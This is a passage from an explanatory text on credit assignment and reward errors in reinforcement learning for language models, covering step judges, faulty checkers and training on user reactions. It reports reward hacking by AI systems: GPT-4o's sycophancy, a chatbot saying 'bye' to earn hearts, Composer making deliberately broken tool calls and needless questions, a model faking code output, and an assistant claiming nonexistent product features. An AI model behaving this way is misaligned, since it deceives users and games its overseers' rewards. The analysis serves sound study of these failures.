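*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses an idea similar to AIVAT's, but to improve how an agent learns rather than to measure how well someone plays. In the paper's example, Alice plays football badly with children she has just met, but a strong teammate, Megan, scores the winning goal. An ordinary policy gradient makes everything Alice did more likely, because her team had an even chance beforehand and then won. A baseline that includes Megan's skill, which Alice discovered only during the game, would have predicted the win, so Alice would learn almost nothing about her own play from it.

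The method therefore replaces the usual baseline with one that also depends on Φ, a summary of what happened later. Φ may include only information that doesn't depend on the action being judged. Under that condition, the average update stays correct and the difference between reward and baseline varies no more than with the usual baseline.

Suppose the company's network is down on 10% of nights, which stops both export tools. If the agent uses each tool half the time, the ordinary baseline is 0.74, and a failure on one of those nights pushes the agent away from the tool it used. A baseline that takes the network into account is 0.82 on other nights and zero when the network is down, so a failure during an outage has no effect. Using this baseline reduces the variance of the updates by about 35%.

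In most tasks the agent isn't given such a summary and has to learn it. One network is trained to extract, from the whole run, information that predicts the reward. A second is trained to guess the agent's action from that information, and the first is penalised whenever the guess succeeds. If information about the action gets through, the baseline can account for the action's own effect, and the agent then attributes the whole result to luck and learns nothing.

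Mesnard and colleagues tested this in a small computer game where an agent could pick up a key, collect ten apples and then use the key to open a door. Opening the door gave a reward of 1. Each apple gave 1 in some games and 10 in others, at random, and this variation could hide the value of the key. An ordinary method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while the new method learned to do so quickly and consistently. In a separate test with almost no noise, the new method did somewhat worse than usual because it attributed some of the reward from its action to chance.

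*Skill or Luck?* (2024) instead splits the total reward into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part outside its control. Both approaches resemble a reviewer who uses later information to measure luck rather than to condemn the decision, as a reviewer with outcome bias would.

### One reward for many steps

A long run makes it harder to tell which action mattered. When an agent takes 100 steps and gets one reward at the end, every step gets the same credit, whether the agent was choosing a tool or tidying the report. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) estimates, from a rough calculation rather than a measurement, that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is then about 100 times lower than in a single-turn task.

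Early rewards make the problem worse. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a test in which the agent's first choice leads to one of two branches. The first branch gives a reward of 1 after 100 steps if the final action is right. The second gives a reward almost immediately, but only half the time and regardless of what the agent does. Methods that couldn't link a reward to a choice made 100 steps earlier learned to choose the second branch, although it was worth only half as much on average.

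One remedy is to replay part of a run. The method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks a stretch of actions that may have been decisive. It then continues the task several times from just before the stretch and several times from just after it, and compares the success rates. If the stretch helped, its actions get extra credit.

These replays are noisy too. Suppose the export agent chooses each tool half the time, so choosing the better one raises its chance of success from 74% to 88%. With eight replays from each point, the estimate of this 14-point gain has a standard error of 19 points. The method adds credit for positive estimates but doesn't subtract any for negative ones, so chance will sometimes raise a useless step's credit and never lower it.

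### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Another remedy is to have a judge score the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in school mathematics. Models that learned from final answers got about as many answers right as models that learned from steps, and needed fewer labels. But feedback on steps, or a learned judge that imitated such feedback, was necessary to keep faulty reasoning out of solutions with correct answers.

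For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to difficult math problems. A judge model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers. Both judges chose among many finished solutions, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model trains against such a judge and can learn its weaknesses.

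Later work trained models against step-level judges, and the results were often bad. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in training rewards. In one, 43% of the model's gain in reward vanished when the researchers rephrased its answers, because the judge had been rewarding style. In another, a step-level judge supplied the whole reward, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. About 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset may also be wrong. A judge can also get worse during training, because the model starts to write answers unlike those the judge learned from.

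A safer design limits the judge's role. One study in the review used the step-level judge only when every attempt in a group had failed, and scored all other groups by their final answers. The model did not learn to exploit the judge.

RetroAgent, the system that ranks its lessons by how well they have worked, also uses a limited form of step reward. The agent estimates what share of the task it completed, and Zhang and colleagues add a bonus of

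max(0, φ − Φₓ)

where φ is that estimate and Φₓ is the highest average success rate that any earlier group of attempts reached on the task. An agent that finds the right product but fails to buy it can therefore still earn something. The bonus shrinks as the agent improves, which limits what it can gain by overrating itself. But one lucky group raises Φₓ permanently, and honest progress may then earn nothing. RetroAgent succeeded more often than plain GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 9 to 27 percentage points, though its written lessons contributed to that as well.

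For the export agent, a judge could reward looking up both success rates in the log and choosing the option with the higher rate. A server error would then not affect the reward. This works because the right procedure is known and easy to check. If the judge were a model that only read the agent's explanation, the agent might learn to mention the log without using it.

### When the reward is wrong

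Rewards for final results contain mistakes too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a checker that makes random errors. The result depends on

J = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

If J is positive, the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The hypothetical judge of the export runs described earlier, who is right 72.7% of the time on both successes and failures, has a J of 0.45.

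In theory, a positive J only delays learning, but a delay can lower the final score because training eventually stops. Rad and colleagues trained a model to write programs. With J at 0.3, it scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the kind of error in the rewards, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were correct.

Models differ in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of the labels wrong, but with 90% wrong the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. *When Can LLMs Learn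 to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama models got worse at mathematics once half the labels were wrong. Their training rewards hardly changed, which suggests that they were memorising the wrong answers.

The Qwen results probably exaggerate how harmless noise is. Completely random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. No model can learn mathematics from random rewards, so something else must have caused the gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training led the model to recall answers it had already memorised, but researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

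Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimals and deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the model learned to use another format. But when the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% with a correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 64%.

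Whether the checker's errors derail training depends on whether the model can find the pattern behind them and whether following it damages the real work. The checker's initial error rate doesn't predict this, because few answers contain "python" at first and a test before training would find hardly any errors.

Randomness in the environment causes problems even when the checker is correct. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained small models on a bandit task and on Frozen Lake, a game in which moves have partly random results. The models often improved at first and then collapsed. On the bandit task, their reasoning was varied at first but came to repeat the same stock phrases. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse or prevented it, especially when the baseline came from a separate network. But this rule would also select tasks that succeed half the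 time whatever the agent does, because their rewards vary the most, even though the agent can learn nothing from them.

According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet studied how a faulty checker affects training on long agent tasks. In the export example, such a checker might reward the completion message, which the rival tool can send even when rows are missing. Training with small steps and large samples would then move the agent steadily towards that tool.

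## Training on users' immediate reactions

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions can collect millions of ratings, each within seconds of an answer. With that much data, random noise almost averages out. But the ratings can still measure the wrong thing, and this was part of the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring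 the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift toward them. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

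OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, more simply blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new thumbs signal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

The update had passed most of its tests. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. But A/B tests rely on measures like thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. Training had rewarded the same kind of approval, so the test was unlikely to show that approval was the problem. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert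 testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because users reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but had no launch test for it, so it had a reason to look further when its testers were uneasy. Calling the decision wrong is therefore not just outcome bias. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

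### A precise answer to the wrong question

Collecting more ratings averages out noise, such as a user's bad mood, but it doesn't correct for users approving of answers that later turn out not to have helped them.

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to go ahead with a plan, and the company is choosing between an agreeable style and a candid one.

| | Agreeable | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give a thumbs-up at once | 80% | 74% |
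| Users who say a month later that the answer helped | 50% | 62% |

The company collects a million immediate ratings, half for each style. The agreeable style leads by 6 points, with a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% interval from 5.8 to 6.2 points. This is an excellent estimate of the difference in approval, but it misses the difference in benefit by 18 points and has the wrong sign. Another million ratings would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

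If the company instead asks 100 users of each style a month later, the standard error is 7 points. The estimate is rough, but the candid style comes out ahead about 96% of the time, so these 200 later answers are more useful here than a million immediate reactions.

The figures are invented, but experiments have found similar gaps. Fortune (2026) reports one by the research network CESifo with 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days. The chatbot users thought the conversations went better than they would have with a person, but they ended up lonelier. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of participants who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes followed its advice, but two to three weeks later they were no better off than a control group. Neither experiment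 trained a model on ratings, so they show only that a good conversation is weak evidence of a lasting benefit.

### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta has published a much more detailed test of training on reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They trained one model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on at least a million live prompts each:

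| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said it in every message, even to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

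Noise was also a problem. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a million prompts produce roughly 1,000. The evidence that the 9.7% gain wasn't due to chance was only moderate (p = 0.034), though it was very strong for the 28% gain.

Han and colleagues had good reasons for choosing hearts. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages a user hearted on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who already enjoy a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. If so, training it to earn more hearts might not bring more people back. The French experiment also suggests that coming back is a doubtful measure of benefit.

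### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models on live reactions several times a day. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or ignore the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

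0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

In September 2025, Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored fewer. That is more convenient for them, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was better.

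Acceptance can also be a misleading signal. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, a rival to Cursor, for the highest acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code, and reports a 20% increase with a new model. Cursor's full reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should reduce the same problem.

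Cursor's programming agent, Composer, works on larger tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, and runs the new version through a set of tests before releasing it. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor doesn't give margins of error, but it calls the signal noisy and says progress requires large batches.

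Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without helping anyone. In one, Cursor had discarded every example in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success, an attempt with valid calls earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

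The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it learned to avoid risky ones by asking clarifying questions instead. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and write the code. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Tab can also avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but in its case this is useful because the user didn't ask for a suggestion.

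Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because users are trying to get something done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The argument is stronger for code than for personal advice, since a programmer often finds out within minutes that a program doesn't run. But a security hole may stay in the code for months, and until someone finds it, the edit that introduced it counts as one the user kept.

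### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

One way to narrow the gap is to show people what an answer leads to before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with a simulated shop assistant that knew the features of three products. The customer had to ask about them. For instance, a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution might buy one because the assistant said it had that feature.

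Liang and colleagues trained the assistant on 10,000 comparisons, with a language model playing the customer. In ordinary training, the customer rated the assistant right after the conversation. In the new method, the customer rated it after a simulation showed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, because the assistant learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

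They then tested both assistants on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the requirement had a value of −1, no purchase 0, and a suitable purchase up to 1, depending on its price. The first row alone shows no meaningful difference between the two assistants.

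The simulation's forecast mainly needs to be independent of the assistant's claims, so that the assistant can't earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, but a mistaken forecast can still lead to a high rating for bad advice.

The shop was also an easy case because luck didn't affect whether a television had the resolution. But if someone takes sound career advice and the new employer then goes bankrupt, they will probably rate the advice poorly afterwards. Ratings after the outcome therefore remove some of the bias of immediate approval but introduce outcome bias. Showing the person several possible outcomes, in proportion to how likely they were, should reduce the outcome bias.

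Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look less far ahead. For each possible reply, a model plays the user for a few more turns of conversation. The reward depends on how well the whole conversation achieves the user's goal, how much text it takes and how engaging it is. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation.

In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%. But it also asked in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%, so looking ahead doesn't automatically prevent the needless questions that Composer learned to ask. The method also looks no further than the end of the conversation, so it doesn't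 measure whether the document later served its purpose.

### What waiting costs

The most direct remedy is to ask the same people again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks users for a rating after a conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping. If a related email arrives later, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows the user the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

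Eight people used it for two weeks. Of their 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed between the two ratings in 40 of these conversations, falling in 32. One participant passed on a workplace policy from ChatGPT with complete confidence, then learned from a colleague that it had been repealed.

The drop in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and it was one of five qualities the researchers tested. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Being asked for ratings repeatedly may also have made people more critical, as one participant reported. The study shows that such ratings can be collected, but they accumulate slowly.

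Slow feedback is a larger problem for a product like Composer, which gets a new version every five hours. Feedback that arrives after two weeks is about a model 67 versions old. Cursor wants to train on data from the current version, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. To use the late feedback, it would have to update much less often or accept old data. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer anyway as agents take on longer tasks, but they think it will also be clearer, since users will judge a finished piece of work.

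Asking users later whether an answer helped also requires many users. To detect a rise from 60% to 62% in the share of people helped, with the same test and power as in the earlier comparison of tools, a company needs about 9,300 replies for each version. If one user in 20 replies, it has to ask 186,000 users of each version. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users can do that, but a small company can't. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't.

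Simulated users are faster, but *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that using them assumes both that the simulated reactions match real people's immediate reactions and that those immediate reactions predict the long-term result. In the example with the two styles, the agreeable one would still win even if the simulation reproduced the thumbs ratings perfectly.

For personal advice, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose easier substitutes for follow-up questions. A judge could score each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's view. With more effort, a model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. Both methods have to be checked against real outcomes first, or they may only add another biased signal. Critics object that follow-up questions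 are noisy and intrude on privacy, and Anderson and colleagues accept that the questions should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible.

They suggest using follow-ups first to evaluate models, and using them for training only once they have proved reliable. Evaluation needs far fewer follow-ups because it doesn't require one for every update. A company could keep training on immediate reactions and ask a random sample of users a few weeks later whether the answers had helped. If approval rises from one version to the next while fewer users later say the answers helped, the company should stop rewarding that kind of approval, no matter how many people gave it.
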